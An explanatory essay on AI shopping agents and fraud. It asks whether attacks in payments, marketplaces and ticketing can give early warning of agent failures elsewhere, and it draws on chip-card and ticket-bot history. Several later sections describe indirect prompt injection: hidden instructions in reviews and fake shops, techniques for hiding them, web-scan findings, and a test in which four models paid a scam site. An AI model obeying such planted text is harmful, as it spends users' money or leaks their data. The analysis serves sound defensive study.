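# Fraud-heavy sectors as an early warning of AI agent failures

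## AI agents that handle money and the fraud they meet

An AI agent is a language model that acts on someone's behalf through tools such as a web browser, a messaging account or a payment card. For example, an agent can find a television, fill in the shipping address and pay for it, rather than only recommend one as a chatbot would. Agents reached ordinary shoppers in growing numbers during 2026 and operated in online marketplaces, card payments and ticketing, where fraudsters were already active. Their performance there matters beyond shopping because the same models also read email, write software and process paperwork in places where fewer people have so far had a reason to attack them.

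### One purchase, step by step

A card payment usually involves five parties. The cardholder has a card from an issuing bank, which approves or refuses each charge. The merchant has its own bank, called the acquirer, which collects the money. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the two banks and sets the rules they both follow. (American Express often acts as both the network and the issuing bank.) Using an AI agent adds a sixth party, the company that runs the agent, known as the agent provider. The card industry wrote most of its rules before any such company existed.

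Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a television that works with a games console and costs less than $500. Fraud is possible even at this step, because an attacker who takes over the shopper's account can give the instruction instead. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* gives the example of a thief who hacks an Amazon account, or clones a phone and orders by text message. After a successful login, the retailer has little reason to doubt who is buying.

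Next the agent searches. It reads results pages, product descriptions, reviews and perhaps messages from sellers, nearly all written by strangers. This step probably exposes the agent to fraud more than any other. Fraudsters have long manipulated search engines to bring people to scam sites, and Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes them adapting the same methods to how shopping agents rank results.

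Visa describes a scenario in which an agent choosing a seller comes across a counterfeit shop built specifically for agents. The shop looks legitimate, passes automated security checks and charges far less than the market price. An agent whose job is to find the best deal will tend to favour it because of that low price. Visa gives no count of actual cases.

The next step is payment, for example through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026 for its personal agents, called "dots". The shopper adds a card once, then before each purchase reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card. Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real number, according to OpenAI's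 *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The merchant's bank sends the payment request through the network to the issuing bank, which approves or declines it.

A merchant's own fraud filter may reject an AI agent's legitimate purchase because it looks fraudulent, an error the trade calls a false decline. Retailers spent years tuning these filters to stop automated checkouts, and Pogorelec (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that they now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones.

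A token should make it much less profitable for the fake shop in Visa's scenario to harvest card details and reuse them elsewhere. It doesn't stop a shop from taking a single approved payment and shipping an empty box. The approval step helps only if the shopper notices something the agent missed, and a competent fake shop will show the correct items and total.

Merchants still handle delivery, returns and customer service for ChatGPT Wallet purchases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). A dishonest merchant can therefore send a counterfeit or nothing at all. The cardholder can dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card, which may reverse the payment (a chargeback). Wallet purchases keep the card's usual protection in eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item.

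A purchase that the agent made by mistake is harder to undo. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks hold the customer responsible, on the view that someone who hands over a card has authorised the purchases that follow. Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider that covers such mistakes. Some customers also commit fraud at the dispute stage, known as first-party fraud, by falsely claiming that a purchase was unauthorised, faulty or never delivered. They can also falsely claim that an agent made the purchase by mistake.

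### Four cases that look alike

News about AI and fraud often conflates four largely unrelated situations. In the one most relevant to early warning, a fraudster uses a fake shop or doctored listing to deceive an honest shopper's agent into acting against the shopper's interests.

Some fraudsters run AI agents of their own. Visa uncovered a network of fraudulent websites, each with a conversational AI agent that posed as customer support. The agents kept victims talking for days or weeks and steered them away from calling their banks, which kept the sites running longer. Most of the alarming statistics are about this kind of fraud. Visa counted a rise of more than 450% over six months in posts mentioning "AI Agent" on underground forums, though that measures discussion rather than actual fraud. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a poll by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention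 company, in which 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the United States and Britain put the AI-assisted share of attacks at 40% on average. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't measure how easily a shopping agent can be tricked.

A fraudster's script can also pose as a customer's shopping agent, and a shop that wants business from such agents has to let some automated visitors in. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 so that merchants could check an agent's identity and keep malicious bots out. PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which a Visa subsidiary commissioned, reports that only 23% of merchants surveyed in early 2026 could clearly identify AI-driven traffic.

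Agents can also fail when no fraudster is involved. In a benchmark that Visa (2026) published on November 5, 22 AI models from 12 labs each took on 15 shopping challenges, such as buying a television or a laptop. The shopper leaves some requirements unstated, so the model has to ask about them. If no product fits, the model should buy nothing. A correct choice counts only if the model has learned enough to justify it. The models passed 57.2% of runs overall, with the best passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. According to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), many wrong purchases came from questions the agents never asked, such as whether the television had to work with games.

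That error rate makes deceptions hard to count. A shopper who receives the wrong television cannot tell from the product alone whether the agent misunderstood the request or text on a product page steered it. Because honest mistakes are this common, complaints about bad agent purchases could include a great deal of fraud or almost none.

### The usual frauds

Marketplaces bring together strangers who will probably never deal with each other again. Fake sellers take payment and ship nothing, or ship counterfeits. Some buy or hijack an established account for its good ratings, and some pay for reviews. Others persuade buyers to pay outside the platform, where its refund policy doesn't apply. Dishonest buyers claim that a parcel never came, or return a box of junk instead of the item.

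The classic payment crime is shopping online with a stolen card number. Thieves buy the numbers in bulk and first make tiny purchases to learn which ones still work, which the industry calls card testing. They also take over bank and shopping accounts with stolen passwords. In other scams, the victims send the money themselves because someone has persuaded them that they are dealing with their bank, a supplier or a relative. These scams are difficult for banks because the real customer approved the transfer.

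Ticketing adds scarcity and a deadline. Fraudsters sell forged tickets, sell one genuine ticket several times, or list seats they don't own but hope to get later. The buyer often discovers the fraud at the gate, weeks after paying. Ticket sellers also try to stop resellers whose bots buy up the stock within minutes, and since 2016 US law has banned getting around a ticket site's purchase limits. A fan's agent that waits for a sale to open and then buys as fast as it can behaves very much like a reseller's bot.

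### Planted instructions and authorised attacks

Most of these tricks work on both people and agents, but agents also have a weakness that human shoppers lack. A language model takes in its user's request and the web page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which instructions the model should follow. An attacker can therefore try to make an agent act against its user by planting instructions in content the agent reads. For example, a sentence in a product review, perhaps in white letters on a white background, could tell any AI assistant to disregard the other sellers and buy from this one, or to paste the customer's address into a form. A person would not see the sentence or would ignore it, but a model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks in which the attacker types to the model directly.

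Visa's counterfeit shop works without planted instructions. It presents a fake business and a fake bargain as real, and an agent that believes both naturally decides to buy. A model that ignored every planted command could therefore still buy from a shop that doesn't exist.

Companies look for both kinds of weakness by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws before anyone else does. Unlike thieves, red-teamers are paid whether or not the attack would have earned anything. To test a shopping agent, they might build a fake shop, plant a line of text in a review, give the agent an ordinary errand and record what it buys and what it gives away. They often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work.

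### How far agent purchasing has come

In late November 2026, agent purchasing was growing fast from a very small base. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026) tracks orders that agents complete themselves, from finding the product to paying, at merchants that use the fraud-prevention company Forter. Between November 26 and 30, there were 197 times as many of these orders as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order in the 2026 season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar surge at the payment company Stripe. According to Stripe's chief economist, agent spending on Black Friday was 95% higher than on the Friday before, and one in three of the shoppers involved were buying through an agent for the first time.

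AI shopping can grow by a large multiple and still be small. Wahba cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that found AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, and Target's chief executive told analysts in November that agents accounted for only a small amount of sales. Visa's October earnings call gave the same impression, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026).

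Polls give much higher figures, mostly because they measure something else. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) reports that 59% of consumers planned to use AI for holiday shopping that weekend, but this includes anyone who wants gift ideas from a chatbot. Consumers are less willing to use an agent when it has more control over their money. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey of 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, 56% would let an agent search and compare products, 35% would give it their saved payment credentials, and 6% would grant it full autonomy. Bacudo's *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (2026) reports that 23% of 2,065 Americans in a separate Visa survey trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. The figure rose to 61% when the question named Visa as the company in charge, though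 Visa had some commercial interest in that result.

The products reflect this caution. ChatGPT Wallet is open only to adult US subscribers on the ChatGPT Pro plan and asks them to approve every purchase, although OpenAI expects users to delegate more later, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Some shops keep agents out altogether. Amazon blocks other companies' agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

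Agent orders have shifted from commerce protocols to stores' ordinary web pages, and this may matter more for fraud than the growth. With a protocol, the store hands the agent a structured checkout, while on ordinary pages the agent clicks and fills in forms as a person would. Ordinary pages carried 15% of the agent orders that Forter tracks in the week of September 7 and 80% in the week of November 23. Much of the increase came from Muse, an agent that Meta introduced in September and that placed 53% of agent orders in the last full week of November. An agent that uses a protocol may still read ordinary pages while it searches, but an agent like Muse also pays through them, so on a fraudulent site it fills in a payment form that the fraudster wrote.

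Agents now spend real money in sectors full of experienced thieves. The amounts are small but growing fast, and a person usually still approves the purchase. This raises the question of whether fraud in these sectors is a leading indicator, a measure that changes early and reliably enough before an event for someone to act on it. Here the event would be agents failing under attack elsewhere, such as in a hospital's billing office or a company's legal department. A separate question is whether marketplaces, payment systems and ticketing make good testbeds, meaning simulated or limited real settings in which people can try agents under attack. The answers could differ, because a payment company might run excellent trials but learn little about the hospital if thieves who want card numbers use tricks that nobody would use there. Fraud figures might also give good warning of trouble in other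 sectors even if no merchant let researchers experiment on its customers.

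## The argument for treating these sectors as leading indicators

In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart propose tracking several measures that tend to behave unusually before a currency crisis, in which a country's money suddenly loses much of its value. When a measure crosses its threshold, it counts as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. They choose each threshold to balance false alarms against missed crises.

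Their method suggests judging any leading indicator by three measures. Lead time is how long before the event the signal appears. The hit rate is the share of events that the signal preceded. The false-alarm rate is the share of occasions without an event on which the signal appeared. For AI agents, the signal might be a doubling of fraud against shopping agents within three months, and the event might be serious losses through agents in hospital billing within the next two years. Someone has to write both down in advance, because after any disaster it is easy to find an earlier scare that seems to fit.

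Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents in another sector have a 10% chance of failing seriously. The signal appears in 80% of the cases where failure is coming and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. Out of 100 such sectors, 10 are heading for failure and 8 of those give a signal. Of the other 90, 18 give one too. That makes 26 signals, 8 of them correct:

P(failure | signal) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

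The signal triples the estimated risk of failure to 31%, which means more than two thirds of the alarms are false. Without a signal, the risk falls to about 3%. When failures are rare, cutting false alarms improves the signal more than catching every failure. A perfect hit rate would raise the 31% only to 36%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 47%.

A precaution that would completely prevent a loss is worth buying, on average, if it costs less than the chance of failure times the loss. At a 10% risk, a hospital should already buy any such precaution that costs less than 10% of the possible loss. The signal raises the risk to 31%, so it changes the decision only for precautions that cost between 10% and 31% of the loss.

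The IMF describes a useful leading indicator as one that behaves abnormally before crises and gives no false signals in normal times. Real indicators fall short of this standard. Edison tested and extended the threshold method at the US Federal Reserve, and *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* reports that the method helped to identify vulnerable countries but raised many false alarms and could not predict exactly when a crisis would come.

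A closer comparison is sentinel surveillance in public health. To track flu, a health authority has a limited number of clinics or hospitals report cases in the same way every week, often with laboratory samples, rather than trying to count every case in the country. The best sites are places where a disease appears early and staff record it well. Marketplaces, payments and ticketing look suitable on both counts, since fraudsters are already there and most transactions leave a record.

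But flu doesn't avoid a clinic that tests for it, whereas fraudsters leave a target that has become harder to rob, and some of them go elsewhere. A fall in fraud at a payment company could therefore mean that fraud is about to rise at another company, while a fall in flu at a sentinel clinic is usually good news for the next town.

### Four premises

No single work seems to set out the whole case for using these sectors as an early warning of agent failures. People usually make parts of it separately. Put together, it needs four premises:

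1. Attackers go first where success pays quickly.
2. The weaknesses they find there belong to AI agents generally.
3. The resulting harm appears in data, and someone can trace it to agents.
4. The warning comes early enough to act on.

The strongest reason to believe that attackers will start in these sectors is that they can easily turn a success into cash. New York's attorney general investigated a ticket reseller with more than $40 million in annual revenue (Schneiderman, 2016, *Prepared Statement for the Record*). Someone who tricks an agent in a legal department gets a document and still has to find a buyer for it. However, attackers who don't want money, such as a spy or a resentful former employee, might well go to the legal department first. Payment companies are also used to thieves, so even an attacker who wants money may prefer an easier target.

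The weaknesses may be general because the same models run shopping agents and office agents. A model that can't reliably separate its user's instructions from the text of a product review has the same difficulty with an invoice or an email. The objection is that many frauds exploit the agent's task and would work on any model. Visa's imagined counterfeit shop attracts agents looking for a low price, so it wouldn't attract an agent that processes insurance claims. The claim about money is also in some tension with the claim that the weaknesses are general, because the quick payout that brings attackers to shops first makes shops unlike most other places where agents work.

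Harm should be easier to see in payments than almost anywhere else. A cardholder notices a strange charge and complains, and the bank already has the date, the amount and the merchant. A company whose agent leaked a contract might never find out. But the official fraud categories are older than shopping agents. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) counts only payments that a third party made without the cardholder's agreement. It excludes payments that a deceived cardholder authorises for goods that never arrive. By that definition, if a shopper approves an agent's purchase from a fake shop, the loss doesn't count as payments fraud.

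Early losses should be small while shopping agents spend little and ask before buying, so people may have time to learn from these losses before agents do more important work with less supervision. The main objection is that agents already work in other sectors. An attacker who finds that a planted instruction works in a product review can try it in an email the same afternoon, while a hospital needs much longer to change its software. The time between the two attacks could easily be shorter than the time it takes to collect and publish figures on the first and respond to them, in which case the warning would come too late.

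The argument depends on all four premises being true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

AI agents are too new for anyone to test the timing directly, but fraud has moved between places before, and the dates of two of those moves are known fairly well.

### Card fraud before and after chips

Older payment cards store their data, including a verification code that never changes, on a magnetic stripe. A criminal who copies the stripe can make a counterfeit card and use the code again. A chip creates a new code for each payment, so a copied code can't be used again. The chip standard, called EMV after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, does little to prevent fraud in remote purchases (online, by post or by phone), because the customer gives only the card number and no terminal reads the chip.

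Britain introduced chip cards between October 2003 and February 2006. *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* (Sullivan, 2013) shows that losses from lost and stolen cards began to fall in 2005, but losses on remote purchases rose from £183 million that year to £328 million in 2008.

Counterfeit losses also rose, from £97 million to £170 million. The new cards were supposed to prevent counterfeiting, but they still had a magnetic stripe. Criminals copied the stripe and used the copies wherever shops and cash machines still accepted them, especially abroad. British card losses peaked at £610 million in 2008 and fell to £341 million by 2011, after more of Europe adopted chips and more online merchants began using 3D Secure, an extra identity check.

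Similarly, remote purchases made up 8.4% of the value of French card payments in 2011 but 61% of the value of card fraud.

The United States kept the magnetic stripe for much longer. In March 2009, Sullivan warned in *Can Smart Cards Reduce Payments Fraud and Identity Theft?* that this would make the country an attractive target. The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* reports that fraud on US-issued bank credit cards rose 70% between 2004 and 2010. That fits the warning, but it doesn't show how much of the fraud had come from abroad. The US rate of in-person card fraud was more than three times the rates in Australia, France and Britain in 2012, 2015 and 2016, according to the Atlanta Fed (2020), which lists the smaller share of chip payments among the causes. This also fits the warning, but a high rate in one country is not direct evidence that criminals moved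 there.

The American switch to chip cards provides a better test because its date was set in advance. US card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that, from October 1, 2015, a merchant without a chip terminal would become responsible for in-person fraud losses if the customer's bank had issued a chip card (Hayashi, 2025, *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*). More than two years before that deadline, Sullivan published forecasts based on what had happened in Europe.

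The table compares them with later US figures, in cents lost per $100 spent. The debit card figures come from Hayashi and cover cards used on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks. The figures for all cards come from Gerdes and colleagues and from Federal Reserve slides (2018).

| Sullivan's forecast in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Counterfeiting will fall, but will remain a problem while cards keep a magnetic stripe | Debit: 9.0 cents in 2015, 6.6 in 2017, 9.1 in 2021 |
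| Fraud with lost or stolen cards may rise if US banks accept signatures instead of PINs | Debit: 1.6 cents in 2015, 4.5 in 2021 |
| Remote fraud will rise | All cards: 15.45 cents in 2015, 18.71 in 2016 |
| Total losses could fall by up to 40% if the US follows the European pattern | All cards: 13.55 cents in 2015, 13.46 in 2016 |

Sullivan predicted the direction of change and the weak points well. In 2018 the networks dropped even the signature requirement, and Hayashi thinks the lack of PINs may explain why fraud with lost and stolen cards is higher than in other countries. Counterfeiting may have returned because criminals copy the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. The hoped-for fall in total losses hadn't happened by 2016, though one year is too short to judge.

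Gerdes and colleagues report that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Some of that increase reflects more online shopping. Dividing the losses by the fraud rates implies that remote spending grew by about 11%. At a constant fraud rate, that growth would have raised remote losses to only about $3.8 billion, so most of the increase came from a higher rate.

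A later study, *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025), looked at debit cards over a longer period and found no surge after the switch. On the same three networks, remote fraud had already risen from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, and it rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since Gerdes and colleagues included credit cards and used a different survey. But their series ends in 2016, so it can't show whether the jump was the start of a trend.

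Hayashi offers two reasons for the missing surge. Criminals could still copy magnetic stripes and use stolen cards, so they had less need to move online. And by 2015 American banks and merchants already had fairly advanced defences against remote fraud, which Hayashi attributes to the size of the American online market. If Europe's experience had prompted those defences instead, heeding the warning would have removed the evidence that it was right, which is a general problem in judging warnings.

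The experience of Britain and France gave the United States a usable warning about chip cards. People recognised it in advance and had years to respond, although the industry ignored the part about PINs. But it was a poor guide to the size and speed of the change. In an April briefing, the Kansas City Fed (2013), where Sullivan worked, described the coming effect on fraud patterns as "hard to predict". Economists continued to use the comparison. Four years after the switch, King (2019) at the Atlanta Fed was still extrapolating from Britain, France and Australia to the United States.

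Slow data would be a more serious problem for agents. Sullivan credited Britain's recovery partly to its system for tracking each type of fraud. The United States had no such system, and he told the Richmond Fed in 2014 that "we don't have good fraud statistics". The Federal Reserve did not publish its detailed figures for 2016 until October 2018. Agent purchasing is growing so fast that two-year-old figures would date from when the market barely existed.

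The chip card precedent is also an easy case, because thieves in Britain and the United States attacked the same kind of card, which used the same standard. A shopping agent and a hospital's billing agent differ much more, so the precedent is only weak evidence that failures in the first would warn of failures in the second.

### Ticket bots and the rest of retail

Ticket bots are profitable for resellers partly because artists often charge less than fans would pay. GAO's *Event Ticket Sales* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, attributes this partly to artists wanting to avoid a reputation for greed and to make sure that shows sell out. Whoever buys the tickets first can resell them and keep the difference. In records that New York investigators collected from six brokers, resale prices averaged 49% above face value.

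New York introduced civil penalties for using ticket bots in 2010, but many resellers kept using them. Schneiderman describes one bot that bought more than 1,000 tickets to a U2 concert within a minute. Investigators also found messages in which a bot user said only the risk of criminal charges would make him stop.

The federal ban of 2016, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, announced its first cases under the law in January 2021. The three brokers faced a judgment of more than $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million, because they couldn't afford the rest. These cases haven't ended the practice. In October 2026 the US government sued the broker REPS & Company, accusing it of buying more than 18 million tickets and making $120 million by reselling them, according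 to WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026).

Meanwhile, bots were buying other scarce goods. By late 2018 lawmakers were campaigning against "Grinch bots" that bought up popular toys before Christmas, and in 2021 Rappler described bots that bought game consoles, graphics cards and shoes. As with tickets, a popular toy bought at its normal price can sell for much more once the shops run out.

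Anyone who understood ticket bots in 2016 could have predicted this, but evidence that someone did is hard to find. Schneiderman came fairly close when he asked Congress to make sure the law covered apps and future sales platforms as well as websites, but he was still talking about tickets. Senator Tom Udall's *Udall, Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Stop Cyber Grinches from Ruining Holidays* describes a broader bill, which would extend the 2016 law's approach to online shops in general. Its sponsors included people behind the original act, but bots were already buying up toys by the time they introduced it.

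It isn't certain that bots were buying tickets before they were buying other retail goods. Showing that would take comparable counts of bot purchases in ticketing and other retail over time, and the available figures are much cruder. For example, Congressman Paul Tonko's *Stopping Grinch Bots* (2025) cites reports that bots make up about half of all retail web traffic. We can infer little from that figure about how many toys bots buy, and we can't tell from it when they started.

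Ticketing gave lawmakers a remedy they could reuse, though it had a poor record. In 2025, nine years after the original act, they again proposed extending it to retail. The Senate version went to a committee on December 17, and wtfvote.us' *Stopping Grinch Bots Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later step. So even after people had seen the connection between ticketing and retail, they were slow to act on it.

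Ticket bots are therefore weak evidence for early warning. Chip cards are better evidence, because someone published forecasts in advance and later figures supported several of them. Neither case can supply a false-alarm rate, because both are remembered for trouble that did appear in more than one place. A proper estimate would start with a list of fraud scares compiled before anyone knew which would spread, including those that came to nothing. Until someone compiles that list, the 20% in the worked example is a guess.

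## Adversarial pressure and how it is measured

The early-warning argument assumes that attackers go first where success pays quickly. Testing this assumption requires a measure of the adversarial pressure on systems in a given sector. Pressure rises when attackers make more attempts, become more skilled, adapt faster after a method stops working, or stand to earn more from a success. These factors don't always rise together. When thousands of people paste a joke into their websites, they produce many attempts with almost no skill. A gang that spends a month studying one payment company makes few attempts but may be far more dangerous.

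Pressure is separate from exploitability, the chance that an attack of a stated kind and effort succeeds against an agent, and from harm, which is what the victims lose. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's billing agent falls for 10% of attacks but meets only five a year, while a shopping agent falls for 0.1% but meets 100,000. The hospital can expect one successful attack every two years, and the shopping company 100 every year, although the hospital's agent is 100 times easier to fool. A quiet year therefore doesn't show that the hospital's agent is safe. The hospital can't use red-team competitions to estimate how much pressure to expect either, because the organisers decide how many people attack and what they earn.

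### When an attack pays

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) try to explain why so few people get hacked. Most internet users ignore most security advice, and in one survey 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet by the estimates they cite, fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked each year. They argue that a thief who attacks in bulk needs to make a profit across everyone he attacks, so a few easy victims aren't enough.

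For a single method of attack, their formula comes to this:

expected profit = (1 − b) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C

Here p is the chance that a given target falls for the attack, and G is what the thief would gain from that target. b is the chance that a bank or another company stops the fraud, and C is the cost of reaching all n targets. A thief who only wants money attacks when the result is positive and no other attack pays better.

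Their main example is a thief who guesses that people use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose 1% of people do, and a script can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The thief then gets into one account for every million people he tries. Because the method is simple, perhaps 100 thieves try it and all reach the same accounts, so each can expect only a hundredth of the money.

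Criminals can also ignore a known attack because an easier one pays as well. Researchers had found a way to make European payment terminals accept a chip card without the right PIN. Thieves had little reason to use it, because the same shops accepted American cards that had no such protection. Shopping agents may now be escaping some attacks for the same reason, if people are still easier to rob.

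Password thieves also have to get the money out of the account. Banks can reverse most transfers, so the thieves need "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. Even large operations can earn surprisingly little. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made its owners $2.7 million.

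Herley calls an attack scalable when doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. An instruction planted on a web page is scalable because the page costs about the same whether ten agents read it or ten thousand. Attacks that need work on each target are much harder to run at a profit, because the attacker has to know whom to pick. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and he needs one success in 20, he must find a visible trait that is about 500 times more common among the targets worth attacking than among the rest. An attacker who plants an instruction can skip this search because the agents come to him, but he still needs enough of the page's visitors to be agents that can spend money.

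Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thief builds a fake shop with a hidden instruction telling agents to buy a worthless product. Building the shop and pushing it up the search results costs $2,000, and it attracts 100,000 visits. The instruction works on 2% of the agents that visit. Each pays $60, and banks stop or reverse half the payments. The thief can expect to collect 60 cents per agent visit.

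| Share of visits made by agents | Purchases | Money the thief keeps | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | $300 | −$1,700 |
| 1% | 20 | $600 | −$1,400 |
| 5% | 100 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% | 200 | $6,000 | $4,000 |

The attack breaks even when agents make about 3.3% of the visits. A red team would measure the same 2% success rate whether agents made 0.5% or 5% of visits, because the agents are equally easy to fool. But a sensible thief builds none of these shops below the break-even point and as many as he can above it. Real thieves have different costs, so some would start earlier than others and attacks would increase more gradually. Bain's estimate that AI assistants make up less than 1% of retailers' web traffic may therefore help to explain why attacks that work only on agents are still rare.

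If developers improved the agents so that only 1% obeyed, the break-even share would double to about 6.7%. This would also protect unimproved agents, as long as the thief couldn't tell them apart from the improved ones. Florêncio and Herley describe the same free-riding among people with bad passwords. The protection would last only until agents became common enough to make the attack profitable again.

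The table assumes that the thief builds the shop only for agents. A thief who runs a fake shop for people has already paid the $2,000, and adding a hidden paragraph costs almost nothing, so even at 0.5% the extra $300 is nearly all profit. This is a good reason to expect attacks on agents to appear early in sectors that are already full of fraud, even if agents aren't common there.

Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that the model leaves out attackers who act from curiosity, revenge or a wish for fame, and those who target one particular victim. This is a large gap here because most planted instructions on the public web don't seem to be about money.

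### What scans of the web have found

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers first looked for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because security articles quote the same phrases as examples. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to classify each suspicious text by its purpose and by whether it fitted the page around it, and people checked the results.

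Many of the remaining cases were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners advised assistants on how to summarise their pages. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business, or tried to keep AI systems out, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a few attempts to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer, and most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

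The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying numbers, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. At that pace the category would roughly triple in a year, while agent purchasing has been growing much faster. If both trends held, there would be fewer malicious pages per agent, but each page could affect far more agents. A count of pages can't show which of these effects mattered more.

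The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so the search would miss, for example, a dishonest seller's message to a buyer's agent. The latest snapshot is from February, well before Meta introduced Muse and agent purchasing began growing rapidly.

Khodayari and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the counts missing from Google's report. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive, for nearly 4,000 phrases and then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of these instructions, and the most common one asks the AI system to return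 random numbers.

Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions in the archive, often to protect their content or to identify bots. Another 18% appeared in material that outsiders write but a platform publishes, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Comments and other contributions from visitors made up only 1.8%. Attackers therefore seem to have rarely used reviews to slip instructions into someone else's product page so far, at least on pages that an archive can reach.

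Security companies have published more alarming examples, but they don't say how many pages they searched to find them. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes 22 techniques for hiding instructions or getting them past a model's safeguards, including shrinking text to nothing, encoding it, and repeating it in several languages. The paper comes from Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks.

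One page in the collection advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also had 24 planted instructions, apparently meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve the scam. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt to do this, but knows of no confirmed case of it working on a deployed ad checker. Other pages tried to make agents buy running shoes, take out a subscription, donate money or send $5,000 through PayPal.

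Attempts to trigger unauthorised payments were a small part of what Unit 42 saw. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Destroying data came second at 14.2% and getting past content moderation third at 9.5%, so unauthorised payments made up at most 9.5%. Unit 42 rates the severity of each attempt by the attacker's intent rather than the outcome, so a crude command to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it.

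The advertisement for glasses shows more effort than the pranks, though not necessarily adaptation. Someone who tries 24 versions at once may not know which will work. To measure adaptation, researchers would have to revisit the same attacker's pages after developers fixed a weakness and check whether the instructions had changed.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes prompt injections that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026. Two targeted payments. One asked for $5,000 and was on a site that Unit 42 had already listed, and the other steered agents towards a donation link. Sewani argues that the exact sum and step-by-step directions in the $5,000 request show that its writer intended immediate use. The request could just as well be a joke, since asking every visiting AI system for $5,000 takes little effort.

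Sewani also takes repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. But most of the instructions Khodayari and colleagues found were repeated too, including the requests for random numbers, so people may be copying each other. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares Google's and Forcepoint's findings and reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

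A better measure of pressure would be the number of planted instructions agents encounter per million pages they read. Agent providers are best placed to count them because they can check the pages their agents open, including those behind a login. Publishing separate figures for shopping and office work would also let readers compare the sectors directly.

### From attempts to victims

By July the examples included a fake documentation site for a software library, described in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). The site's owner had filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help would be likely to find it. The owner used hidden text and data intended for search engines to tell the agent that it needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and to direct it to a payment page. Human developers who visited the site also saw a request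 for payment, so the scam targeted both people and agents.

Zscaler, a security company, built an agent that could browse and pay, and tested it on the site with 26 models. The test ran in an isolated sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

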